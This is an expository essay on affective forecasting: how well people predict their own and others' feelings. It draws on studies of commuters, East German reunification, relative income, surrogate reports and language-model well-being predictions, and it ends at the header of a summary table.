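Errors about particular emotions need not make the overall forecast wrong. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* (Patel and Urry, 2024) lists a recent study in which people running a race had overestimated how nervous and frustrated they would feel and underestimated how confident and proud they would feel. All four forecasts were too pessimistic, yet the runners' forecasts of how pleasant they would feel overall showed no significant error.

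This was the only study on the list that directly measured both separate emotions and overall pleasantness. Most of the others asked about several emotions and combined the answers into positive and negative totals. Such totals can hide errors like the one about harassment, because the negative total is the same if people expect anger but feel equally strong fear. Patel and Urry do not yet know whether people predict overall pleasantness better or worse than separate emotions.

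They also found few recent studies of calm feelings such as contentment. The Australian participants in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* overestimated how excited and enthusiastic they would feel the next day, but not how relaxed or peaceful. If reviewers make the same error, they will expect too much excitement from a plan and may undervalue one that mainly offers a quiet life.

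### Why people rarely find out

The pleasantness of a conversation depends partly on the other person, and people tend to underestimate how interested that person is in talking. Chicago commuters thought they were more interested in talking than the people around them were. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that this belief sustains itself because passengers who see a silent carriage conclude that nobody wants to talk and stay silent too, which leads others to the same conclusion.

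In London, only 14 percent of participants said they regularly talked to other commuters. Being told to talk seems to have changed some people's minds. Afterwards, those in the conversation group rated themselves more likely to talk to someone the next day than those who had travelled as usual (1.46 against 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 4). Of the 127 people asked to talk, 28 did not, but they mostly said they had trouble finding someone, not that anyone had turned them down.

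People also fear disliking the other person, lacking conversational skills, and boring them, according to *The Nudge Effect of “Happy to Chat” Badges*. Someone who avoids conversations because of these fears never finds out whether they were justified. People do have good reason to avoid harassment, but they may still go for years without learning how they would react to it.

It is less clear that wrong forecasts are especially common in social situations. Psychologists have looked for them there, but nobody has compared a representative sample of social and solitary activities. Non-social events can also turn out differently than people imagine. In the American diary study in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, participants said in a quarter of the evening reports that the day's unwelcome event had not gone at all as expected, and in a few cases it had not happened.

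These findings apply most directly to plans that change how much time people spend together. If a plan replaces private kitchens with shared ones, a reviewer may imagine walking into a room of strangers and having to say something, and conclude that residents would be happier eating alone. She could be wrong for the same reason as the Chicago commuters. Starting a conversation may also be easier there than on a train if everyone expects it. But the commuters chose whom to talk to and got off after one journey, while residents would meet the same neighbours every evening. The Psychologist suggested that regular commuters might fear this kind of repeated contact, and none of these experiments tested it.

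### How a correct forecast of each part can give the wrong total

Even a reviewer who knows which features of a plan are pleasant and which are unpleasant can reach the wrong overall verdict. Suppose a plan brings residents a gain worth 3 points and a loss worth 2, leaving them better off by 1. The table shows what happens if the reviewer exaggerates the gain, the loss or both.

| Forecast | Gain | Loss | Total |
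| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| Both doubled | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| Only the loss doubled | 3 | 4 | −1 |

If she doubles both the gain and the loss, she expects too much of the plan but is right to approve it. If she doubles only the loss, she rejects a plan that would have made people better off, even though she was right that the gain was good and the loss was bad.

More generally, let G be the true gain and L the true loss, and suppose she multiplies the gain by g and the loss by l. Her forecast is then

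predicted total = g × G − l × L

If G is larger than L, she wrongly expects a net loss when l/g is greater than G/L. In the example, G/L is 1.5, so l has to be more than 1.5 times g. Two smaller errors in opposite directions can be as harmful as one large one. If she underestimates the gain by 20 percent and overestimates the loss by 20 percent, both come to 2.4 and the plan's advantage disappears from her forecast.

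Such uneven errors are plausible. Immune neglect makes people exaggerate bad events more than good ones, and the American diary participants were too gloomy about both their pleasant and their unpleasant feelings. An empathy gap can have the opposite effect. If a plan has a gain of 2 and a loss of 3, a comfortable reviewer who halves the loss will expect +0.5 and approve a plan that leaves people worse off by 1. (Errors about how long feelings last can change the totals in the same way.)

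This arithmetic assumes that gains and losses can be measured on one scale and added, which may be false for some losses, such as losing the right to vote. Where the assumption holds, a verdict is fairly safe if the forecast gain and loss are far apart. If a plan's forecast gain is 10 and its forecast loss is 2, a reviewer would have to be wrong by a factor of five before her verdict changed. If the figures are 3 and 2, the errors in this research are large enough that she should treat the result as a near tie.

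People can therefore be trusted to know that hunger is unpleasant and friendship is pleasant, and often which of two familiar days will be better. Judging whether a whole way of life would be an improvement requires knowing much more. A reviewer may not even know whether a feature that nobody has experienced, such as having an AI companion from birth, is a gain or a loss. Mistaking one for the other does more damage than exaggerating its size. If she counts a true gain of 2 as a loss of 2, her total is off by 4 points.

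## East Germany after reunification: relative standing when a whole society changes

Most people in the studies so far, from the commuters to the dialysis patients, predicted or went through a change in their own lives while the society around them stayed much the same. A reviewer of social plans has to judge changes that affect everyone at once, as reunification did in East Germany in 1990. East Germans exchanged a communist state for West Germany's laws, markets and currency, and the household survey that Lucas used to study disability recorded what many of them expected from the change.

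### Forecasts for five years ahead

*How Well Do Individuals Predict Their Future Life Satisfaction?* (Frijters, Haisken-DeNew and Shields, 2003) compares the happiness that 2,725 East Germans aged 21 to 64 predicted with what each of them reported five years later. Interviewers asked them how happy they were with their life as a whole and how happy they thought they would be in five years, both on a scale from 0 to 10.

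| Year of forecast | Expected in five years | Reported five years later | Overestimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1991 | 7.31 | 6.38 | 0.93 |
| 1992 | 6.97 | 6.33 | 0.64 |
| 1993 | 6.74 | 6.41 | 0.33 |
| 1994 | 6.58 | 6.55 | 0.03 |

In 1991, East Germans expected to be about as satisfied by 1996 as West Germans already were. Their actual satisfaction in 1996 was almost a full point lower than they had predicted. West Germans were also too optimistic, but only by 0.29 points in 1991 and by less than 0.1 from 1993. *How well do individuals predict their future life satisfaction?* (Frijters, Greenwell and colleagues, 2009), the published version of the study, also concludes that most East Germans greatly overestimated the gains at first and that their average forecast was right by 1994. Their forecasts became more accurate mainly because they expected less. Between the first and last rows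 of the table, forecasts fell by 0.73 points, while the satisfaction people later reported rose by only 0.17.

Whether East Germans were right to expect any improvement depends on the starting point. Easterlin and Plagnol (2008), in *Life Satisfaction and Economic Conditions in East and West Germany*, found that average satisfaction in the East was 6.59 in June 1990, a few months before formal reunification, and about half a point lower in 1991. Satisfaction did rise from its 1991 level, as people expected, but the gain they expected was nearly four times the gain they got (roughly, because the two studies used slightly different samples). By 1996, satisfaction was no higher than it had been in June 1990.

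East Germans might have given flattering answers in June 1990 out of habit from living in a police state, or because they were elated that it was ending. Easterlin and Plagnol doubt that either effect was large. The same people rated their satisfaction with work and childcare above 7 out of 10 but with the environment and the availability of goods only a little above 3, so they were willing to report dissatisfaction.

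Although the 1994 forecasts were accurate on average, individual errors were still large. The root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical miss that gives extra weight to large ones, was about 2.3 points for the 1991 forecasts and about 2.0 for the 1994 forecasts. The variances Frijters and colleagues report imply that the correlation between forecasts and later satisfaction rose from about 0.30 to 0.37. East Germans had learned how satisfied people like them would be on average, but their forecasts were only slightly better at predicting who would be more satisfied than others.

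### Why the forecasts were too high

In the 1991 forecasts, people with less schooling and people living near the border with the West overestimated their future satisfaction more than others did. People who had already moved to the West overestimated by 1.35 points more than otherwise similar people (with an uncertainty range of about 0.5 to 2.2). Younger people were also further off, but that is partly normal for their age. *Unmet Aspirations* (2023), which matched 132,609 forecasts from the same survey to their outcomes, reports that people overestimated their future satisfaction by 9.8 percent at age 21 and underestimated it by 4.5 percent at 68, in East and West alike. In 1991 the average East German of working age was off by about 13 percent.

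Together, these personal differences explained little. Frijters and colleagues attribute most of the systematic error to something the whole population shared, and take the error's disappearance as a sign that people learned. They tentatively conclude that such forecasts are fairly good in normal times but not in "times of great transition".

They also acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish a bad forecast from an unforeseen shock. East Germans may have correctly predicted how they would feel in a thriving economy, but then lived in a weaker one. According to Easterlin and Plagnol, unemployment in the East rose from around 11 percent in 1991 to 19 percent in 1999. However, Emmler and Fitzenberger (2021), in *Temporary Overpessimism*, found that East German workers overestimated their risk of losing their jobs immediately after reunification. Because these workers expected job losses,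 at least in the short run, it is harder to attribute the whole error to unexpected unemployment.

Focalism may also explain the errors. Between 1990 and 1999, East Germans became much more satisfied with the environment and the availability of goods, but less satisfied with their work, health and childcare. Someone imagining reunification could easily picture full shops, but may not have thought about a nursery place she had always taken for granted. This explanation fits the pattern of the errors, but nobody tested it.

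### Comparing themselves with West Germans

Another explanation is relative standing, which is how a person's income or position compares with that of their reference group. East Germans may have expected to enjoy West German goods without expecting to feel poor next to West Germans.

There is some evidence that East Germans compared their lives with those of West Germans. Delhey and Kohler (2005), in *From Nationally Bounded to Pan-European Inequalities?*, used a 1998 survey in which Germans rated their own living conditions and those elsewhere from 0 to 10. Most of the 473 East Germans rated their own conditions below those in the West. Those who saw a smaller gap were more satisfied with life, even after the researchers adjusted for income, standard of living, occupation and education. Comparison with the other part of the country also mattered more to East Germans than to West Germans.

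The study measured comparison by subtracting each person's rating of the other place from their rating of their own conditions. The weakness of this measure is that anyone pleased with their own conditions will score well against every country. Consistent with this, the comparisons with Poland and Hungary also correlated with life satisfaction. Part of the result may therefore only mean that people who are satisfied with their living conditions are also satisfied with their lives.

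*Über die materielle zur inneren Einheit?*, a German working paper from 1999, found that differences in individual living conditions explained only part of the gap in satisfaction between East and West. It lists collective comparisons between the two regions as one explanation for the rest, along with political beliefs and people's views of their own situation. If this is right, giving an East German family the income of a similar West German family would not be enough to close the gap.

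East Germans were comparing themselves with West Germans before reunification. Hyll and Schneider (2016), in *Social Distress and Economic Integration*, found that those who felt deprived relative to West Germans were more in favour of the coming reunification. Their later study, *Income comparisons and attitudes towards foreigners* (2018), looked at East Germans who had friends or relatives in the West. Distress at comparing incomes with them made people's attitudes towards foreigners more negative. Relative standing can affect how people treat one another as well as how satisfied they are.

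### One person's gain and everyone's gain

Someone who imagines having twice the income usually pictures a larger flat and better holidays while everyone else stays as they are. A plan that doubles all incomes would change the neighbours' flats too. To see how much this could matter, suppose that

satisfaction = 0.2 × ln(own income) + 0.8 × ln(own income / average income)

where ln is the natural logarithm, so that each doubling of income counts the same. The weights of 0.2 and 0.8 are invented for illustration. The first term is the benefit of the income itself, and the other is the effect of relative standing.

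If one person's income doubles and the average hardly moves, both terms rise, and she gains

0.2 × ln 2 + 0.8 × ln 2 = 0.69

If everyone's income doubles, her income relative to the average stays the same, so she gains only 0.2 × ln 2 = 0.14. A reviewer who judged the plan by imagining only her own income doubling would expect five times the real benefit. She would also overestimate fivefold the harm of a plan that halved everyone's income.

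The answer also depends on whose average income people compare their own with. Suppose an East German with an average income sees it rise by 50 percent, as do all other East Germans, while West Germans earn twice what East Germans used to. If she compares herself with other East Germans throughout, her satisfaction rises by 0.08. If reunification makes her switch to comparing herself with West Germans, she goes from earning the average to earning three-quarters of it, and her satisfaction falls by 0.15 although she is much richer. But if she had been comparing herself with West Germans all along, her satisfaction rises by 0.41, because she has partly caught up with them.

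East Germans could therefore have been disappointed because reunification changed whom they compared themselves with, but this would not apply to those who already envied the West in 1989. Hyll and Schneider's results suggest that many did, though contact with West Germans presumably became more frequent after reunification. The large prediction error among people who had moved to the West fits a change in comparison but would also fit homesickness.

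### Neighbours' earnings and public tax records

Better evidence that relative standing affects satisfaction comes from outside East Germany. Luttmer (2004), in *Neighbors as Negatives*, matched a survey of Americans to average earnings in the areas where they lived. According to World Database of Happiness' *Luttmer (2005)*, the data cover 8,944 people living as couples, who were followed between 1987 and 1994 and rated their happiness from 1 to 7. Among people with the same income, those with higher-earning neighbours were less happy. Using data on the same people at different times, Luttmer found that this result was not explained by unhappy people tending to live in rich areas, or by people there using the word "happy" differently.

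*Study Ferrer-i-Carbonell (2005)*, in the same database, covers 16,000 Germans between 1992 and 1997. People were less satisfied with life when others of similar age and education in their part of the country had higher incomes. Each comparison group was entirely within the East or the West, so the finding does not show that East Germans compared themselves with West Germans.

Richer neighbours can also be good for people. *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) separates four ways other people's income can matter: it can pay for public goods, raise the cost of living, change what people expect to earn, or affect them directly through envy or altruism. In American data, the overall effect of other people's income was positive when they lived close by and negative when they lived in the wider region. In small German neighbourhoods, people with richer neighbours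 were less satisfied in the West but not in the East, where a neighbour's success may have been an encouraging sign. A single weight for relative standing, like the 0.8 above, combines all these effects.

Norway provides a cleaner test because people's knowledge of each other's incomes changed suddenly there, for a reason unrelated to their happiness. In 2001, Norwegian tax records became easy to search online, so anyone could look up what a colleague or cousin earned. In *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*, Perez-Truglia (2020) used surveys from 1985 to 2013 and found that this change widened the happiness gap between richer and poorer people by 29 percent and the gap in life satisfaction by 21 percent. He thinks some of this, though probably not all, came from people changing their minds about how their incomes compared with other people's.

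Nobody had to become richer or poorer for this to happen. A planner could therefore describe two societies with the same distribution of income and leave out the rule that makes life harder for the poor in one of them. Small details of such a rule may also matter. According to the American Economic Association, Norway began letting people find out who had looked up their records in 2014, which Perez-Truglia thinks might discourage snooping on friends.

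### Choosing between two worlds

If relative standing matters so much, people might give up money for it. The economists Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people to choose between two worlds. In one, they would earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000. In the other, they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. A third of them chose the first world. When all the amounts were four times as large, 48 percent chose the smaller income with the higher standing, perhaps because people who already have $200,000 have less use for more.

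In the model, if the two weights add up to 1 and w is the weight on relative standing, someone should prefer $50,000 in the poorer world whenever w is more than one third. With the invented weight of 0.8, nearly everyone should have chosen the poorer world, but two-thirds of respondents chose the richer one. Relative standing may matter less to most people than the illustration assumes, or it may matter a great deal and they failed to foresee this while thinking about the money. We cannot tell which from the survey, since nobody went on to live in either world. People may also have chosen the richer world for everyone's sake, whatever it would do to their own mood.

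*Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?*, a sceptical review of such surveys, argues that the answers depend on how the survey is designed and how much the respondents know, and that people's real choices show that they care more about what their income can buy than about outranking others. This is a good reason not to take the percentages literally. It is a weaker objection to the results from Norway, because people can dislike finding out that they are poorer than their colleagues even if they would never take a pay cut to avoid it.

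### Does economic growth make a country happier?

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that richer people are happier than poorer people in the same country, but that average happiness does not seem to rise as the country grows richer. This became known as the Easterlin paradox. Relative standing would explain the paradox, because growth cannot make everyone richer than average.

Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged the paradox in 2008 with much more data. They found that people in rich countries are more satisfied than people in slightly poorer ones, and that average satisfaction tends to rise as a country's income grows. They suggested that relative income might not matter at all. Easterlin and his colleagues replied that satisfaction rises and falls with booms and recessions, but that the relationship between income and satisfaction disappears in trends over ten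 years or more.

This dispute extended to East Germany. *Money Does Matter!*, an earlier paper by Frijters and his colleagues, attributed much of the rise in East German satisfaction during the 1990s to rising incomes. Easterlin and Plagnol objected that most of this rise was a recovery from the drop after June 1990. They also followed the East Germans for longer and found that satisfaction fell again after 2000. East German incomes had levelled off by then, but they had fallen relative to the German average. In West Germany, household incomes rose by about 15 percent between 1984 and 2004 while satisfaction drifted slightly downwards.

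This is suggestive, but Easterlin and Plagnol's main comparisons rest on one average per region per year, and much else happened in Germany in those years. They also count satisfaction with income as a measure of relative income. This measure followed life satisfaction most closely, but people can be dissatisfied with their income because their rent has gone up, without comparing themselves with anyone.

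Even if relative standing matters, growth could make people a little happier. In the illustrative model, an economy growing at 2 percent a year doubles everyone's income in about 35 years and raises average satisfaction by 0.004 each year. A single recession would hide a trend that small for a long time, which may be one reason the dispute has lasted half a century. Adaptation could also flatten the trend, although it did not erase the gains of the Swedish lottery winners, whose neighbours had not become richer with them.

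Growth's effects on health and survival are separate from its effect on reported satisfaction. A society that can afford clean water and vaccines saves children's lives whether or not average satisfaction rises on a 0-to-10 scale.

### Do people foresee the comparison?

Luttmer and Perez-Truglia show that relative standing affects how people feel, but not that people fail to predict this effect. Evidence of such a failure is scarce. Easterlin proposed a mechanism in 2001, in which people picture their future income but assume that they will want only what they want now, so they always expect to be happier later. But Frijters and colleagues found that only 44 percent of East Germans over the 1990s expected to be more satisfied in five years, while 35 percent expected no change and 21 percent expected to be less satisfied. Their analysis also did not separate the part of the prediction error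 that came from comparison with the West. That would require data on where people expected to stand relative to others, as well as on how satisfied they expected to be.

An experiment on social media suggests that people can take a collective change into account when asked. In 2023, Leonardo Bursztyn and his colleagues asked American students how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The researchers used real payments, so students had a reason to answer honestly. Students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if other students stayed. But they would have paid $28 for everyone at their university, including themselves, to leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram.

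The students seemed to value the platforms highly when asked only about themselves, but they would have paid to have everyone leave. A student who leaves alone misses what everyone else is talking about, but there is less to miss if everyone leaves. A planner that added up what each student would pay to keep an account would conclude that the platform does students good, even though many would prefer a university without it.

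The amounts are also predictions, so they don't show how students would feel after four weeks without TikTok. These students also knew the platform well and could remember life with fewer people on it. East Germans in 1991 knew that reunification was happening to everybody, and their forecasts were still almost a point too high. Reminding a reviewer that a plan changes everyone's position may therefore help, but nobody has shown that this would make her forecast accurate.

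She would also have to predict whom the residents will compare themselves with. If a plan covers one region and leaves a richer one next door, its residents may compare themselves with their neighbors, as East Germans did. If it covers the whole world, they can compare themselves only with one another, with their parents, or with lives they know from films. The same income could feel like a gain or a loss depending on the comparison, and she may not find that comparison in the plan's description.

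## Speed dates and language models: attempts to improve forecasts

When East Germans imagined life in a reunified country, nobody had lived in one yet. But most events have already happened to somebody, and a forecaster can ask that person how it felt. Psychologists call the answer a surrogate report. In a grant description listed on Grantome, the researchers who developed this idea call earlier attempts to improve people's imagination disappointing and propose avoiding imagination entirely. They quote the seventeenth-century writer La Rochefoucauld, who advised anyone longing for something to "first examine how happy those are who already possess it".

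### Five minutes with a stranger

*The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues, 2009) tested that advice on speed dates. Female students each predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute date with one of eight men, then went on the date. Some based their prediction on the man's photograph and a profile he had written. Others knew only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. After predicting, each woman received the other information too, so they all went into the date knowing the same things.

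Predictions based on the other woman's report were off by only half as much as those based on the profile and photograph, according to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*. Few of the women believed this. Asked which information would have helped them more, 75 percent chose the profile, and 84 percent chose it for a future date with a different man. Time reports that people kept this preference even after seeing how poor their own predictions were. The result rests on just 25 predictions. (National Geographic counts 33 women, and the other eight presumably supplied the first report on each man.)

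In the second experiment, 88 students wrote a story that would supposedly reveal which of three personality types they had. Half read descriptions of all three types and predicted how they would feel about each result. The others learned only how one earlier student had felt when told she was type C, the least flattering. Everyone then heard that they were type C, people who "sacrifice their beliefs because they seek contentment rather than challenge". Students who relied on someone else's reaction made errors 63 percent smaller, on average, than those who read the descriptions. Another 63 students heard about the experiment, and by a wide margin they expected the descriptions to be more useful.

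The earlier student with the type C result may have begun to explain it away before she reported how she felt. A surrogate report includes whatever recovery and distraction the other person has experienced so far, so a forecaster can benefit from it without knowing about immune neglect or focalism.

Gilbert told the Harvard Gazette, in *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009), that another person's enjoyment is a better guide "than knowing anything about the experience itself". Two experiments with undergraduates are weak evidence for such a general claim. In the speed-dating experiment, every woman had also read the earlier woman's report before she met the man. The report may have affected how much she enjoyed the date, just as people found weak cartoons funnier after hearing that they were very funny. This effect could partly explain why predictions based on the report were accurate.

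The women with the report also learned something about speed dates in general, because they saw how much one person had enjoyed one. The women with the profile had to guess this, and they tended to guess too low. A report about a date with another man might have helped nearly as much, but the experiment did not test this. If it would have, a reviewer could learn something from people who have lived in a society similar to the planned one.

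### Whose report to use

Later studies also found that people are reluctant to rely on surrogates. Eggleston, Wilson and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting what we will like*, write that people commonly believe a description is more useful than knowing how someone else felt, a friend's reaction is more useful than a stranger's, and a friend's advice is more useful than the friend's own reaction. They argue that a stranger can be as good a guide as a friend. Lee, Wilson and colleagues (2015), in *Just because you like it doesn't mean I will too*, report that people in different cultures similarly ignore others' opinions.

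People do use someone else's reaction, however, when the description includes it. In *Sick but satisfied*, people chose between a longer life in poor health and a shorter one in full health. They were more willing to accept poor health if the description said that the person was satisfied with life or with their health, and less willing if it mentioned low satisfaction with health. Low satisfaction made no significant difference when the condition involved extreme pain, perhaps because people had already assumed it. A planner could therefore sway a reviewer by writing that residents are satisfied, even though this could only be a prediction if the society does not exist yet.

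The obvious objection to surrogate reports is that people differ. Gilbert's answer, quoted in National Geographic, is that nearly everyone prefers warmth to cold and friends to enemies, and that people mostly live and work among others who share their tastes. This is convincing for warmth, but less so for a speed date or a film. *Word-of-mouth and the forecasting of consumption enjoyment* (He and Bond, 2013) compares two kinds of report that shoppers find online, numerical ratings and written comments. In the paper's model, which kind leads to better forecasts depends on how closely the shopper's preferences match the reviewer's.

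These differences matter less to someone judging a whole society. Suppose people's feelings about an arrangement vary with a standard deviation of s, and a forecaster averages the reports of n people chosen at random from those who live under it. If she uses this average to predict how one more person will feel, her typical error is

s × √(1 + 1/n)

If she uses it to predict the average feeling of everyone, her typical error is s/√n. If s is 20 points on a 0-to-100 scale, the errors are as follows.

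| Reports | Error for one person | Error for the average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 28 | 20 |
| 4 | 22 | 10 |
| 25 | 20 | 4 |
| 100 | 20 | 2 |

Someone choosing for herself gains little after the first few reports because she may be unlike the people she asks, but more reports keep improving a reviewer's estimate of the average experience. More forecasts based on imagination would not help the reviewer in the same way. If a hundred healthy people all overestimate the misery of dialysis, their average estimate will also be too high. The reviewer should also read the individual reports, because a good average can hide a miserable minority.

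The Happier Lives Institute likewise recommends asking people who live with a problem how they feel. In one study it describes, healthy people expected those with conditions such as diabetes, asthma or epilepsy to rate their happiness at 3.9 on a nine-point scale. The patients' ratings averaged 5.9, close to the healthy people's 6.3. In another, charity donors thought homeless people valued physical needs, such as food, at 8.84 out of 10 and psychological needs, such as meaning and purpose, at 6.81. Homeless people valued both at about 8.5.

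Health economists have long disagreed about whether patients or the public should judge how bad an illness is. *Whom should we ask?* reviews the arguments, including the charge that the public concentrates on the worst features of an illness and the worry that patients make their happiness depend only on "what they come to see as achievable". *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* describes several ways in which people adapt. Someone with bad knees might learn to use a walking stick, give up football for a gentler sport, or expect less from life. Any of these may raise her rating of her health, but an observer might regret that she expects less from life.

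### Widening attention and recalling adaptation

If there is nobody to ask, the reviewer has to improve her own forecast. Football fans made more moderate predictions after filling in a diary of the coming days. *Disability and Sunshine* (Ubel, Jepson and Loewenstein, 2005) tested similar exercises for predictions about disability, one aimed at focalism and the other at the failure to foresee adaptation.

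The exercise against focalism asked people to imagine having a disability and to consider everyday activities such as reading, seeing friends or paying taxes. Hikmiah and Rahajeng (2020) report in *Sawang-sinawang* that it had no significant effect on the quality of life people predicted. They tried again with 196 Indonesian students, who imagined that an accident had permanently disabled them. Each student did one of three tasks and then rated the quality of the imagined life from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (perfect health).

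| Task | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| Rate how the disability would affect eight everyday activities | 45.0 |
| Rate how it would affect yesterday's five longest activities | 39.6 |
| List three things that would get worse, three that would stay the same and three that would improve | 49.9 |

Only the difference between the second and third tasks was significant. Hikmiah and Rahajeng conclude that the third works best, but they had no comparison group without a task, so the ratings cannot show whether any task helped. Students who had just been asked to name three improvements may also have inferred that they should not give life with a disability a very low score.

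The fans' diary may have worked because it did not mention football. In the first two Indonesian tasks, the students had to ask how disability would affect each activity, so they thought about disability throughout. A reviewer who goes through a resident's day asking what the plan changes at breakfast, at work and at dinner might make the same mistake. Writing out the day first and thinking about the plan afterwards would be better. Nobody has tested this explanation.

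The other remedy worked better. People predicted a better life with a disability after Ubel and colleagues prompted them to think about how their feelings about past events had changed over time. Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel (2005), in *The impact of considering adaptation in health state valuation*, suggest that such a prompt might help because healthy people tend to picture only the onset of a condition. The prompt requires no information about the condition, so a reviewer could use it for any plan.

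But a reminder that people adapt makes every hardship look milder, including the ones people don't get used to. The Happier Lives Institute describes a study by Greene, Sturm and Evelo in which people expected others to adapt more readily to depression than to paraplegia, although the evidence suggests the opposite. Someone who took the reminder seriously might therefore apply it more to depression, where it is less justified.

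Some people are already too optimistic about adapting. In two studies by Peeters, Smith and colleagues, people with new disabilities expected to improve significantly in all three areas measured, but later reported little improvement. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?*, however, tentatively concludes that patients in rehabilitation after a spinal injury foresaw their own adaptation accurately, based on how much of their remaining life they would trade for full health. Neither group needed encouragement to expect more adaptation. The prompt therefore suits healthy people judging a disability they know little about, and a reviewer should combine it with evidence on which hardships fade.

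### Learning from experience

As people get older, they can learn from their past forecasts only if they remember how they felt. In a study of kidney transplants described by the Happier Lives Institute, patients expected their quality of life to be about 25 points higher on a 100-point scale a year after the operation, but it rose by 15. They also remembered their life before the transplant as much worse than they had rated it at the time. A patient who remembers it as 10 points worse will think that she gained the full 25 points and that her forecast was right.

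People overestimate their past reactions as well as their future ones. In *How happy was I, anyway?*, Wilson, Meyers and Gilbert (2003) call the error about the past a retrospective impact bias. Morewedge, Gilbert and Wilson (2005) argue in *The least likely of times* that memory can also mislead people when they make a new forecast. For example, someone wondering how annoying it would be to miss a train may think of the time she missed one on the way to a wedding.

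Some people do learn, such as the East Germans whose average forecast was right by 1994. But they were forecasting their own lives in a country where they had already lived for several years. A reviewer could improve her chances of learning by writing her forecasts down, so that she can't misremember them, and by having someone survey the residents later. However, she might approve only one plan for a society in her career, and the first useful comparison could come decades after her forecast.

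### Asking a language model

Language models learn from text that includes many first-hand accounts of illness, unemployment and moving abroad, so a model could work somewhat like a crowd of surrogates. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, using World Values Survey data on 1,000 people from each of 64 countries. They gave four models a description of each person, including age, income, health, job and country, and asked them to predict the person's life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10.

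GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B were each off by an average of 1.57 points and Gemma 3 27B by 1.80, with Claude 3.5 Haiku in between. A simple regression was off by 1.37, but it had an advantage because the researchers had fitted it to the answers of about 51,000 people in the same survey, while the models had no such preparation. The study included no human forecasters, so it does not show whether a reviewer would do better or worse than the models.

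All four models overestimated how much unemployment and poor health lower life satisfaction. Healthy people make the same kind of mistake about illness, and a model may well learn it from their writing. The models also gave too little weight to income and to how free people felt. A reviewer relying on them could worry too much about a plan that leaves people without jobs and too little about one that leaves them without choices. The errors were largest for the least satisfied people, whom a reviewer would most want to find.

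Predictions were also worse for poorer countries with less internet access, which the models had probably seen less text about. After adjustment for people's circumstances, countries' average satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it, but the models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of that level. When the researchers told Claude that life satisfaction in sub-Saharan Africa is typically lower than elsewhere, its predictions for four African countries improved, though a gap remained. Its predictions for countries the statement did not mention also changed.

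Another part of the study tested something closer to judging a way of life nobody has lived. The researchers gave the models made-up research papers about imaginary circumstances. In these papers, people who listened to unicorn voices every day were more satisfied, and people with a dinosaur companion were less so. The researchers then asked the models about people in circumstances the papers had not covered, such as hearing whispers from fairy friends or keeping an ancient dragon as a pet. Predictions by GPT, Gemma and Llama shifted gradually as the wording moved from unicorns towards dinosaurs. Claude's shifted much less, and not significantly. When the researchers swapped which circumstance was good, the pattern reversed.

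Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that the models rely on similar wording instead of understanding. But a person who knew nothing about fairies except what those papers said might well make the same guess. The experiment does show that a model will produce a plausible number for a life nobody has lived, based on whatever the description most resembles. If a planner called its canteens "family kitchens", a model might predict that people would be happier there, even if the meals were the same.

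All four models are several generations old, and newer ones may predict much better. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, studied ten models, most of them more recent. They asked how good or bad it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. Sometimes the model saw one amount at a time, and sometimes it saw them all together. Marks and Vollberg fitted the ratings with a curve of the form

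rating = b × amount^r

If r is 1, a win ten times as large gets a rating ten times as high, while an r close to 0 means that almost every win gets the same rating. The researchers tested two models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, with the amounts shown both singly and together. With single amounts, r was about 0.16 to 0.20, so a tenfold increase raised the rating by only around half. With all the amounts together, r was between 0.87 and 0.98, and a tenfold increase multiplied the rating by between seven and ten. The difference resembles the one between students who saw a single figure for poem sales and those who compared four.

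Most of the models also rated wins as more intense than losses of the same size when they saw one amount at a time. Gemini 3 Flash rated the larger wins about +50 but the larger losses only about −25. People doing the same task had rated the two as roughly equal in intensity. If a model judged a plan's gains and losses this way, it would approve plans in which the two were equal. However, Marks and Vollberg asked how the outcomes would feel to the model itself, not to a user, so the ratings do not measure how well models forecast human feelings. They do show that a reviewer should ask a model the same question in more than one way before trusting its rating.

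### When nobody has lived the outcome

No one has lived in a society that exists only as a plan, so there are no surrogate reports on life there as a whole, and no residents' answers to fit a regression to or check earlier forecasts against. A language model can still produce a forecast, but only from accounts of other lives. Its forecasts are most useful where the plan resembles something that many people have written about.

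The reviewer can still write out an ordinary day before reading the plan, recall how her own feelings about past changes faded, and choose whether to read plans one at a time or together. These exercises may correct an exaggerated forecast, but they give her no new information about the life the plan describes, so they won't correct a mistake about what residents will care about.

She can sometimes find surrogates for parts of a plan. No one has lived in a society without paid work, but people have retired at forty, eaten in communal kitchens for years, or lived on an allowance. Each can report on one feature, but not on how it would feel combined with the others. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, a paper on life-changing choices such as becoming a parent, proposes using the accuracy of people's happiness forecasts to measure how well they can imagine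 such an experience. This works for parenthood because researchers can check the forecasts of people who became parents. For a new society, they couldn't calculate the score until people were living in it.

A trial settlement would provide the missing surrogates. A few thousand volunteers could live under the plan for several years and report how they felt through the day, and the reviewer could rely on their reports instead of her imagination. Volunteers will tend to be people who like the idea, and those who leave early need to be asked too. The volunteers would also still have friends and relatives living the old way outside. The reviewer could therefore learn a good deal from a trial about shared kitchens but less about abolishing paid work, because people outside would still have jobs.

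## What the cases share, where they differ and what carries over

Without a trial settlement, the reviewer can learn how her own forecasts might go wrong only from studies of other people's forecasts. The table compares the main studies.

| What people forecast | For whom | Time span | Error | Proposed cause | How well the finding holds up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
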